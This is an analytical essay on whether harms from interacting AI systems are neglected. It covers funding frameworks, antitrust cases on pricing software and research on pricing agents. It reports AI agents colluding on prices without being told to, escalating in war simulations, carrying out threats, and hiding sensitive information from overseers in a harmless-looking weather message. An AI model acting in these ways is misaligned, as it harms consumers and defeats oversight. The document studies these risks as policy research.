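# How neglected are harms from AI interaction, given competition law, financial regulation and arms control?

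## What would make harms from AI interaction neglected?

Interaction harms arise from how several AI systems act on one another. They can occur even if each system works as its owner intends, so tests on one system at a time can miss them. Software already sets prices, places trades and advises military commanders, and some of it now consists of LLM agents, large language models that plan and take actions. Competition authorities, financial regulators and arms-control bodies have worked on collusion, crashes and escalation for decades. AI safety researchers, and the foundations and laboratories that fund them, took up the same harms more recently. A harm is neglected if few resources go to it compared with what could usefully be spent on it. Whether interaction harms fit that definition depends a good deal on how one counts the older work.

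German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two sellers. This can happen without any program malfunctioning. The usual example in trading is the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour as automated traders reacted to one another's sales. The evidence on war comes from simulation. Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight imaginary nations, and all five models they tried showed some form of escalation, even from neutral starting conditions and with peaceful options open.

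The bargaining example is a thought experiment in which one company's agent threatens to disable a rival's systems unless the rival gives up a contract. The rival's agent has a fixed policy of never giving in to threats, and the threatening agent has a fixed policy of always carrying them out, so it disables the systems even though neither company wanted that.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

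Hammond and 43 co-authors wrote their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems. They sort failures into three modes, based on whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' goals overlap.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. A small driving experiment in the report paired a GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned on American rules, under which drivers pull right for an emergency vehicle, with one fine-tuned on Indian conventions, under which they pull left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning.

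Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but partly overlap. Hammond and colleagues include any outcome among such agents that could be improved for one without making another worse off, such as war, lawsuits or overfishing. In a benchmark called GovSim, groups of language models shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

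Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, and it usually harms someone outside the group. Markets are the standard example because customers benefit when sellers compete.

The petrol stations fall under collusion, and the simulated nations and the carried-out threat fall under conflict. The flash crash doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. Hammond and colleagues place it under two of their seven "risk factors", network effects and destabilising dynamics, which describe how problems spread regardless of the agents' goals. They also exclude risks that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) draws a similar boundary and adds leaks of sensitive information between agents that should not share it.

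The failure modes differ in who has a reason to fix them. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting one another, while conflict and collusion may get worse as systems become more capable. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes a related argument: shared standards and better error handling can reduce miscoordination, whereas conflict and collusion happen because agents gain from them. A company loses money when its delivery robots keep blocking each other, so it will probably pay to fix the problem. But if its pricing agent learns to collude, the company makes more profit at its customers' expense. It therefore seems reasonable to expect commercial developers to fix much of miscoordination and leave a good part of the rest to regulators or philanthropy.

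### How the framework works

Funders in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, often compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. The funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created the framework. The fullest early statement is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which the careers-advice organisation wrote mostly in 2017. It calls the factors scale, solvability and neglectedness, and defines them so that they multiply to the quantity a funder wants, the good done by one more dollar:

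good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The first bracket is scale, the second is solvability and the third is neglectedness. The equation is true by definition because the intermediate terms cancel. The marginal value of funding is the good done by the next dollar, which can be far below the average good done by the dollars already spent.

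Neglectedness in this sense measures only the resources a problem receives. If a problem already receives R dollars, an extra dollar is a proportional increase of 1/R. Diminishing returns come from a separate assumption about solvability, which is that a given percentage increase in resources solves about the same share of the problem whether spending is low or high. On that assumption, the good done grows with the logarithm of R, so the marginal value of a dollar falls as 1/R. A dollar added to a problem that receives $10 million then does ten times as much good as a dollar added to an otherwise identical problem that receives $100 million.

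Why should returns be logarithmic? Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, derived the result from ignorance. Suppose a research problem yields nothing until total spending reaches some threshold, and nobody knows the threshold even to the nearest factor of ten. A natural way to model this is to spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, between a lowest plausible cost x and a highest plausible cost y. The chance that the problem gives way before spending reaches R is then

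ln(R/x) / ln(y/x)

With invented bounds of $1 million and $1 billion on the cost of success, every doubling of total spending adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success, whether from $2 million to $4 million or from $200 million to $400 million. The chance that one extra dollar brings success is the slope of the formula, 1/(R × ln(y/x)), where R is total spending and x and y are the lower and upper bounds, so it falls as spending rises. Years of work without success change the estimate somewhat, because they rule out the lowest costs, but the factor of 1/R remains.

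Cotton-Barratt argues that returns across a whole field, which contains many problems, should look roughly logarithmic even in hindsight. Suppose the problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with about as many at each order, and that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones. Researchers who start with the easy ones get the same total benefit from each order of magnitude, but each takes ten times as much work as the one before. He also tried a less favourable case, in which researchers work on 100 problems in parallel without knowing which are easy. As total effort rose from 200 units to 1,000, the return on an extra unit of work fell to about a quarter of its earlier value, whereas under the logarithmic rule it would fall to a fifth. He concedes that the rule is least reliable near the beginning and the end of a field, which is a problem here because parts of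 the work on AI interaction are close to their beginning.

Other curves are possible. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Open Philanthropy treated returns to grants as logarithmic by default but used a gentler decline for those of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In the GiveWell model, marginal value is proportional to 1/R^0.375, so ten times the resources cut it by a factor of about 2.4. Caspar Oesterheld's *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (2017) points out that these curves differ in scale and shape between causes. The 1/R rule is a sensible default for a poorly understood problem, but there is little reason to trust its exact figures.

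### Counting the work of other fields

R covers people who are trying to solve the problem, but others may be solving it while pursuing something else. In an example from 80,000 Hours, few researchers study ageing directly, yet most progress on preventing it probably comes from general biomedical research. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and treats indirect effort as lowering solvability, because outsiders will already have tried many of the promising approaches. It also allows counting all effort, weighted by relevance.

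The weighted version is easier to use when the outside fields are as large as competition law or financial regulation. Let S be what another field spends, and let w, a number from 0 to 1, be the share of that work that bears on the problem. Marginal value is then proportional to

1 / (R + wS)

In an invented example, funders and laboratories spend R = $10 million a year on alignment-funded work, meaning research intended to make advanced AI safe, and the outside field spends S = $190 million a year.

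| w | Effective resources, R + wS | Marginal value, compared with w = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 11.9 | 84% |
| 0.05 | 19.5 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 105 | 9.5% |

If half of the outside work bears on the problem (w = 0.5), the next alignment dollar achieves about a tenth of what it would if the funder were alone. If only a hundredth does, the dollar achieves about 16% less, and the funder can mostly ignore the outside field. Outside spending, S, is the same in both cases, so a large regulatory budget is weak evidence that a problem is crowded until someone has estimated w. On the gentler curve from the GiveWell model, w = 0.5 would cut marginal value by a factor of about 2.4 instead of ten, which still matters to a funder but would be less likely to settle a decision alone.

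The formula also assumes that each dollar of relevant outside work replaces a dollar of alignment-funded work. But when a regulator needs research before it can act, more spending by the regulator could make that research more valuable.

A common mistake is to measure the problem broadly and the resources narrowly. *ITN 201*, a 2025 guide to such estimates, warns that this inflates the product of importance and neglectedness. For example, someone might count the damage from every cartel, crash and war that AI might worsen, but count only AI safety foundations' grants as spending on the problem. The opposite mistake is to set w to 1 just because a ministry has a relevant word in its name.

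### Four questions for each field

No accounts record w, so one has to judge it from what a field does. Four questions help:

- Does anyone have a mandate over the harm? If no authority has the legal power to act, large budgets in neighbouring areas do little about it.
- Do its powers work without proof of intent or agreement? Much law turns on what people meant or what they agreed. Hammond and colleagues point out that intent is hard to ascribe to simple trading algorithms and that existing law may not reach some forms of AI collusion.
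- Does it study the mechanism? An authority can punish high prices without knowing how two learning programs arrived at them. Its experience will then be of limited help when the programs change.
- Does it affect how AI systems are built? A fine or a trading halt can limit the damage and leave the agents as they were. Alignment researchers mostly want to change the agents, so this question probably bears most on whether the two kinds of work overlap.

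A field with a clear mandate can still have a low w if its powers depend on proof of agreement and none of its work reaches developers. Academic economists have no powers over anyone, but their w can be high if they study the mechanism closely, because they may then do much of the work an alignment funder would otherwise pay for. The answers will give only a rough estimate of w, but they only need to show whether it is nearer 0.01 or 0.5, since that difference would change a grant.

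### Can a problem be too neglected?

The main objection to using neglectedness as a guide is that early work can have rising returns. Šimčikas (2020) reached this objection in *A cause can be too neglected* after looking at animal welfare problems that almost nobody worked on, such as the treatment of baitfish. The first people to work on such a problem have to build up basic knowledge, hire staff who have no experience of it and no mentors, and persuade donors who have never heard of it. The first dollars go to this groundwork and achieve little else. Feng adds other sources of rising returns, including standards and laws, such as AI safety laws, that become more useful as more people adopt them. This applies closely to AI interaction, since a protocol that lets bargaining agents make safe commitments is of little use if only one agent adopts it.

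80,000 Hours replies that diminishing returns are the norm for whole problem areas. It allows that returns might rise at very small scales, but says that even there early work has the extra benefit of showing whether the problem is worth pursuing. Šimčikas largely agrees and calls set-up costs a minor argument that the value of such information can outweigh. The reply is persuasive for a funder prepared to keep funding the area, but less so for one planning a single small grant, which may run out before the set-up costs are covered. Rising returns are thus mostly a reason to concentrate money on a few gaps. Researchers have already done part of the set-up work for studying AI interaction, since game theory is decades old and Hammond found 43 co-authors.

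Another worry is that a field may be neglected for good reasons, for example because competent people looked at it and saw no way forward. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a useful sign only when the reasons for neglect are bad, for example when most people do not value what the work would protect.

### The original claim of neglect

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent extreme suffering caused by advanced AI, made an influential version of the claim in an overview of its multi-agent research, written around 2021. It said that very little technical work outside the Center aimed to prevent the kinds of misalignment that lead to large amounts of suffering, and it expected this to continue. It also said that, relative to alignment, very little work dealt with catastrophic failures of cooperation between systems that are each aligned with their principals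 (the people, firms or states they act for), though attention to that problem was growing. Its reasons for the neglect included that AI safety researchers concentrated on single systems and that multi-agent work draws on more fields than most of them knew.

The Center had reason to stress the gap, since it was describing its own niche and recruiting for it, but its argument for why the gap mattered does not depend on that. Two well-aligned agents can still end up in a ruinous conflict if each misjudges how far the other will go, if neither can bind itself to a deal, if one mistakes an accident for an attack, or if they have made conflicting commitments. Critics answered that smarter systems would work out how to cooperate for themselves, so the work could wait. The Center agreed that they often would, but replied that alignment might fail before there were smarter systems to help, and that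 the first aligned systems would already have to bargain over the design of their successors.

Both statements measured neglect against the rest of AI safety research. The overview covered catastrophic conflict and carried-out threats, not price-fixing or market crashes, so the budgets of competition authorities and financial regulators had little relevance to it and were left out. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues, one of whom worked at the Center, made the much wider claim that the risks of advanced multi-agent systems in general, including those in markets and armed forces, had received too little attention and study. This wider claim is much more open to the objection that other fields already do the work.

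## When does competition law reach pricing algorithms?

Price-fixing has the longest legal history of any interaction harm, so it is a good test of the objection that other fields already address these harms. The main US statute against it dates from 1890, and authorities have brought cases over pricing software for about ten years. Their power to act depends mostly on whether the firms behind the software had an agreement.

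### The agreement requirement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, which courts read as requiring some form of agreement between separate parties. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and the Chapter I prohibition in the UK's Competition Act 1998 also cover "concerted practices". A concerted practice can be looser than an agreement, for example when rivals tell each other their future prices and then act on that information, but it still requires some contact.

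None of this covers tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high by reacting to each other, without any agreement or communication. Take two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road. Each can see the other's price board, so a price cut wins customers only until the other station matches it, and both owners may decide that cutting isn't worth it. Drivers then pay as much as if the owners had met and fixed the price, but the owners have generally broken no law. It would be hard to write a rule against what they did, since a court can hardly order a petrol station to ignore the price across the road. (Lawyers also speak of "tacit agreements", which are real agreements that nobody put into words. Those are illegal.)

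Colluding firms rarely leave a written record, so plaintiffs usually rely on circumstantial evidence. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, set out the usual test in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026). Plaintiffs must show more than similar behaviour by rivals, because firms in the same market often make the same choices independently. They also need "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct that would be irrational for a competing firm, or signs of a traditional conspiracy. In a market with few sellers, motive and seemingly irrational conduct count for less, because tacit collusion produces them too. Collusion between pricing algorithms would be hard to prove under this test, because it would leave the same ambiguous evidence and probably no emails.

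Once a court finds that competitors agreed on prices, it condemns the agreement without examining its effects. Courts judge most other restraints under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

### Cartels that use software

Law professors Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke sorted the ways algorithms might collude into four scenarios. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) adopted these scenarios in *AI and collusion* (2026), its most recent statement on the subject.

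In the first scenario, people agree to collude, as in any cartel, and use algorithms to carry out the agreement and watch for cheating. In 2016 the CMA found that two online sellers of posters had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's marketplace and had used pricing software to carry out the agreement. The software meant they didn't have to stay in touch, but it made no legal difference, and the CMA calls such conduct unambiguously illegal. It would also be illegal for two managers to make such an agreement and tell their LLM agents to follow it.

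### Rivals that share a pricing program

The second scenario is hub-and-spoke collusion, in which rivals coordinate through a shared third party, such as a supplier of pricing software. The supplier is the hub and its customers are the spokes. US courts also look for a "rim", an agreement among the customers.

Under EU law, courts can infer that connection from fairly little evidence. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the administrator of a booking system used by Lithuanian travel agents had sent them a message about a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that national courts could presume that agents who knew of the message had colluded, unless they had distanced themselves from it. Rivals can also break UK law by exchanging sensitive information through an algorithm provider.

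The best-known American case concerns RealPage, the largest US supplier of software that recommends rents for blocks of flats. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, collected private data from landlords' property-management systems, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. The software used one landlord's data to recommend rents to that landlord's competitors.

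The department and several states sued in August 2024 and later added six property managers as defendants. They alleged that the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information through RealPage, and that RealPage had used its data to monopolise the market for such software. They also alleged that the landlords had agreed to use software designed to align their rents. This last claim depended on particular features, including rules called "guardrails" that overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up. Recommendations could not fall below a floor that depended on competitors' data, for instance, but could rise above the corresponding ceiling. RealPage also hosted meetings at which competing landlords discussed pricing strategy.

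The settlement, filed in November 2025, has separate rules for running the software and for training its models. When the software recommends a rent, it may use only the owner's own private data and public information, with narrow exceptions. One exception lets it use another owner's data for a new building with less than two years of records, if the other building is in a different metropolitan area. RealPage may train models on landlords' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Its three existing models may not use geographic variables narrower than a state, and future models trained on such data may not use any narrower than the whole country.

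RealPage must also redesign some features. If the software lets rents rise above the ceiling by a certain percentage, it must let them fall below the floor by the same percentage, which each landlord must choose. RealPage may not require landlords to accept its recommendations or reward them for doing so. An outside monitor will check compliance for at least three years, and the government may inspect the code. The judgment lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four.

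A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*), and a July filing describes the judgment as entered (Justice Department, 2026). Greystar, a landlord that manages more than 820,000 units, had settled with the department in August 2025, according to Courthouse News. In a separate class action, a court in Tennessee approved nearly $360 million in payments to renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). RealPage may still face further legal action, because another ruling left the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia free to seek fines and injunctions (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*).

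The settlement is unusually detailed, for a competition case, about how a company builds its models. Critics still thought it weak, and one, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'*, called it a green light for algorithmic price-fixing across the economy. That seems overstated, given how much the settlement forbids. But it binds only RealPage, and it lets the software react to rents that competitors advertise publicly. If several landlords' programs learned from public rents alone that undercutting is unprofitable, they could keep rents high without breaching the settlement.

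The legal theory behind the RealPage case is about the flow of information, so it applies equally where there is hardly any AI. Agri Stats, a data company, collects figures on prices, output and costs from the accounting systems of competing meat processors and sends them back in detailed reports. Restaurants and grocers that buy the meat could not get these reports. The Justice Department alleged that the exchange helped processors raise prices and coordinate production. Under the settlement it proposed in May 2026, Agri Stats would stop providing sales reports and private pricing information, stop reporting production and costs for individual companies or plants, and offer most of the remaining information to any interested buyer in the country.

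### Two courts on the same hotel software

Two hotel cases show the limits of the hub-and-spoke theory. Both concern software from Cendyn, whose main product, GuestRev, recommends room rates at least daily. Hotels can set it to "autopilot", which sends its prices straight to their booking systems, and Cendyn has advertised that clients accept 90% of its recommendations.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), guests sued several Las Vegas Strip hotels that licensed Cendyn's pricing software. They did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and on appeal they dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the software. Their remaining argument was that the hotels' separate licences, taken together, had raised prices. Judge Carlos Bea, writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected it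 because the licences left every hotel free to set its own rates, with the same incentive to undercut the others. He compared Cendyn to a market-research firm that sells several hotels the same insight into what guests want. Even if each hotel knew that its rivals used the software, it could lawfully use it too.

The ruling has limits. Bea noted that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared confidential data among its clients. The opinion also leaves open whether a firm restrains trade when it hands binding pricing decisions to a third party. That question could matter a good deal once firms let an outside company's LLM agent set prices with no human check. The American Antitrust Institute, in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, objected that the decision would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny even though experts agree that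 such software can raise prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026).

Three months later the Third Circuit let a similar suit go ahead against casino-hotels in Atlantic City. These guests did allege that the software combined the hotels' private data in real time, and that each hotel knew its rivals were supplying data too. A lower court had dismissed the case, partly because the guests could not say exactly how the algorithm passed information between hotels. The appeals judges said this required the guests to explain secret software before they had any right to examine it.

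The guests also cited the hotels' conduct between 2017 and 2019, when combined occupancy fell by 8% while room revenue rose by about 22%. Casino-hotels have a particular reason to cut rates when rooms are empty, because guests who come for a cheap room may stay to gamble. The judges wrote that they could think of no explanation except collusion. That seems too strong. According to the court's own footnotes, casino revenue fell from about 72% of the industry's total to about 55% over the same period, while the share from rooms rose from 11% to 19%. Hotels that were coming to depend less on gambling might have raised their room rates independently. The court has so far decided only that the guests' claim is plausible, and they still have to prove it.

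The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the Las Vegas guests had dropped their claim of an agreement and never alleged pooled data. The Third Circuit borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Under that test, if a man named Bob may not collect confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and tell each one what to charge, an algorithm probably may not do so either. The test works well for shared software but is less useful when every firm runs its own program on public prices, because no one is collecting confidential plans or telling the firms what to charge.

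Two states have passed laws on shared pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, whether public or private. Firms may not use one as part of an agreement in restraint of trade or coerce others into adopting its prices. The law also makes it easier to bring a state antitrust case, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to housing. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that combines several owners' data.

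A firm that builds its own pricing program and feeds it public prices falls outside both laws. The laws are less clear about rivals that build their pricing agents on the same general-purpose language model. California's definition could arguably cover this case, but its drafters were probably thinking of companies like RealPage.

### Programs that nobody told to collude

In the third scenario, which Ezrachi and Stucke call the predictable agent, each firm separately adopts a program that reacts predictably to the market. It might follow a price leader's increases and answer any price cut with a deeper one. If enough firms do this, undercutting becomes unprofitable, and prices can settle at the level a cartel would choose. The people who designed these reactions haven't contacted one another.

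In the fourth, the firm tells an AI system only to maximise profit, and the system learns on its own that coordinating with rivals is more profitable. Researchers have produced this result in simulated markets, including with LLM agents.

Neither scenario fits the main prohibitions. The CMA says that Chapter I applies to predictable agents only so far as the conduct amounts to an agreement or concerted practice, and US law permits a firm to watch its rivals and follow them. The designers of predictable agents may have written down what they were trying to do, but an autonomous system may leave no such record. RealPage, Agri Stats and the hotel cases involve firms that fed data into a shared service or used the same software, not agents that learned to collude by themselves. Margins rose at some German petrol stations after they adopted pricing software, but higher margins do not prove an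 agreement.

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors, a firm cannot escape liability on the ground that an algorithm set its prices, just as it cannot blame an employee. This makes the firm responsible for the algorithm's conduct, but a court would still have to find an agreement or concerted practice, which would be harder if the communication were hidden. The CMA cites an experiment in which AI agents, told not to share sensitive information, learned to conceal it in a harmless-looking message about the weather. If pricing agents did the same, they would be communicating in a sense, but their owners might not know about it, and it is unclear how a court would treat that.

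### Powers that need no agreement

Some authorities can act without proving that anyone agreed. In a UK market investigation, the CMA can impose remedies if it finds that a feature of a market harms competition, whether or not the firms reached a tacit or explicit understanding. The CMA's predecessor used this power in the cement market in 2014. It concluded that the main producers were coordinating, ordered one of them to sell a plant, and restricted the sales data and price announcements that helped them follow one another. Germany gave its authority a comparable power in 2023.

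These investigations suit algorithmic collusion better than cartel cases do, because they start from the outcome. But they are slow, the CMA has to study one market at a time, and it cannot fine firms for past conduct. If the worst that developers face is an order to change their software in a few years, they have only a modest reason to prevent collusion now.

The nearest US equivalent is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not mention agreements. It has been hard to use against tacit collusion. In 1984 an appeals court rejected the commission's case against makers of petrol additives, holding that without an agreement the commission needed at least some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason.

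Joseph Harrington, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a more direct approach in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018). He argued that courts look for an agreement because they cannot observe the strategy that causes the harm, in which each firm rewards its rivals for high prices and punishes them for low ones. Managers keep that strategy in their heads, but a program's strategy is in its code, which an authority can in principle read or test with invented prices. The law could therefore ban certain pricing strategies, whether or not anyone agreed to them.

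Harrington suggested drawing up the list by running learning algorithms in simulated markets, some of which would end up with high prices and some with competitive ones. Researchers would look for properties that the algorithms had in the high-price markets but not in the competitive ones. They would then test the effects of prohibiting algorithms with those properties, including whether the ban made legitimate pricing less efficient.

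The proposal has serious difficulties. Authorities cannot read a modern neural network's strategy from its code, so they would have to rely on testing, and a program that keeps learning may behave differently a month after it passes. A careless ban would also discourage normal competition, because many harmless programs respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices.

A deeper problem is that collusion depends on who else is in the market. A program might learn to keep prices high against a copy of itself but compete hard against something else. The CMA cites work by Keppo and colleagues, who found that more agents, and more varied ones, can make collusion less likely. If so, an authority would have to test a program against a realistic range of opponents before certifying it as safe, and nobody has settled what that range should be. These objections don't refute Harrington's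 idea, but a workable ban would require a good deal of research first.

### How much of the problem the law covers

Competition law does very well on the first of the four coverage questions, whether anyone has a mandate. The CMA has a remit across the whole UK economy and can fine a firm up to 10% of its annual turnover. Pricing consultants can be liable too.

The CMA's powers may not work without proof of agreement, and the methods that authorities use to find cartels have a similar weakness. The CMA recently extended its leniency policy, which rewards firms that confess, to the exchange of sensitive information through a shared algorithm. It also offers up to £250,000 to people who report cartels. Both measures depend on someone knowing about the collusion, so they don't work if two agents have drifted into it without their owners noticing. Screening, in which the authority searches market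 data for suspicious patterns, avoids this problem, and the CMA says that it now screens for algorithmic collusion. But a suspicious pattern of prices doesn't prove an agreement, so outside a market investigation the CMA may be able to do little about what it finds.

Authorities also study, to some extent, how pricing algorithms come to collude. Since 2019 the CMA has built up a directorate of data scientists, engineers and behavioural scientists who can examine algorithms directly. But its statement's explanation of how learning programs come to collude relies almost entirely on experiments by academic economists and computer scientists.

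Competition law influences how firms build AI systems, but unevenly. The RealPage judgment controls training data in detail, but only for one company. The CMA's advice applies much more widely but is not binding. The CMA warns that a traditional audit may not be enough for pricing tools built on language models, and suggests stress-testing prompts and adding explicit anti-collusion constraints. It does not say what those constraints should contain or how well they would work.

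An alignment funder would therefore probably add little on cartels that use software, or on rivals that pool their data, where public authorities and private plaintiffs are already active. But the weight w on the authorities' spending should be much lower for programs that independently learn to collude, because most of that spending goes on finding and proving agreements, and these cases may not involve one.

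## Do AI pricing agents collude without being told to, and who studies it?

In simulated markets, pricing programs often settle on prices well above the competitive level without being told to. Economists showed this for simple learning programs around 2020 and for language models in 2024. They still disagree about how often it would happen in real markets and whether all of it counts as collusion. In March 2026 the CMA saw "no overall consensus" in the field. Because tacit collusion is usually legal, most of the evidence comes from researchers and very little from court cases.

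### How two simple programs learn to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market with two sellers of similar products. In each period, each seller chooses one of 15 prices at the same time as the other, and customers buy from either seller or from neither. Each seller then sees what the other charged, and the game repeats. At the competitive price, neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge.

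Each firm uses Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. The program keeps a table with a score for every price it could charge in every situation, where the situation is simply the pair of prices from the period before. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 scores. Each score estimates the firm's profit from now on if it charges that price. After each period the program corrects one score, the one for the price it has just charged:

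new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this period + δ × best score in the next situation)

The learning rate, α, sets how much one experience changes the score, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future profit counts. At first the program picks prices at random so that it tries them all. It gradually stops choosing at random and charges whichever price has the highest score.

High prices can last because the formula counts future profit. Suppose both programs are charging a high price and one lowers its price. Its profit jumps for that period, which raises the score for undercutting. But if the rival has learned to answer a price cut with a low price of its own, profit is poor in the periods that follow, and the score falls again. After enough repetitions, undercutting scores worse than leaving the price alone, and the program stops doing it. Neither program needs any concept of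 an agreement for this to happen, because each has learned only what tends to follow from its own prices.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result with the profit gain:

profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If a firm would earn 10 under competition and 20 under monopoly, and it actually earns 17, its profit gain is (17 − 10)/(20 − 10), or 0.7. The average gain was between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of experimentation.

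High profits don't prove collusion, because badly trained programs can overcharge by mistake. So once prices had settled, the economists forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other cut its own price at once. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, it typically dropped to about 1.54. In most cases both programs returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the retaliation made the original price cut unprofitable. Most of the extra profit disappeared when the programs had no memory, and so could not retaliate, or when they gave little weight to future profits. This is fairly strong evidence that the threat of retaliation was keeping prices high.

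The profit gain fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. A more serious limitation is that the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle at mid-range settings. A shop that repriced every hour would take almost a century to reach that point, although prices began to rise much earlier.

Other economists doubt that the result would survive better software. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that the outcome depends heavily on whether a program learns only from the price it charged or also calculates what it would have earned at other prices. A program that does both quickly learns that a slightly lower price would have won more customers, so it tends to compete. Others have shown that programs can look collusive simply because they stopped experimenting too early. The forced price cuts answer part of this criticism, since a program that had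 merely failed to explore wouldn't be expected to punish them, but they don't show that firms would choose the kind of program tested.

### What happened at German petrol stations

The rise in margins at German petrol stations, mentioned earlier, comes from the best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024). Stations don't announce when they adopt pricing software, and the economists had no access to the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden breaks in several measures of a station's pricing behaviour. About 30% of stations had these breaks within a four-week window, mostly in mid-2017, when the software was spreading. Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, for instance because their managers are more ambitious, so the study used adoption by a station's headquarters, which the station did not control, to predict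 the station's own adoption.

Margins rose only at stations that Assad and colleagues did not class as local monopolies. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software. The 28% rise that Assad and colleagues reported in a 2020 working paper occurred only where both did. If the software had merely helped stations forecast demand, stations without rivals should have gained too. The pattern therefore suggests that the software weakened competition, but it doesn't show how. The programs might have learned to punish price cuts, or they might have followed fixed rules that their designers wrote.

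### Language models do it faster

An LLM agent doesn't need a long training period in the market because it already has general knowledge of business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents into the same kind of two-seller market for 300 periods. Each agent could see prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, plus notes it had written to itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

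The economists tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability", and the other reminded it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both produced prices above the competitive level of 1.47. With the reminder, prices averaged about 1.69 and the profit gain works out at roughly 0.55. With the profitability warning, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The reminder gave the agents no new information, since agents with the other wording answered yes 20 times out of 20 when the researchers asked whether a lower price would sell more.

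To find out why the wording mattered, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by about 5% of the monopoly mark-up, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The agents' written reasoning therefore had some influence on their prices, but worry about price wars explains only part of why prices were high.

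The effect of a prompt is hard to predict. Joseph Harrington, who also proposed banning certain pricing strategies, suggested telling the agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit, which in theory should weaken collusion. Prices hardly moved, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) describes a much smaller experiment in which two Gemini agents decided how much of two products to make. Agents told to operate efficiently divided the market between them after two rounds, while those told to dominate their competitor took five rounds to reach a partial split. This is only suggestive, since each prompt was tested for ten rounds, but "optimise efficiency" is an instruction a company would plausibly write.

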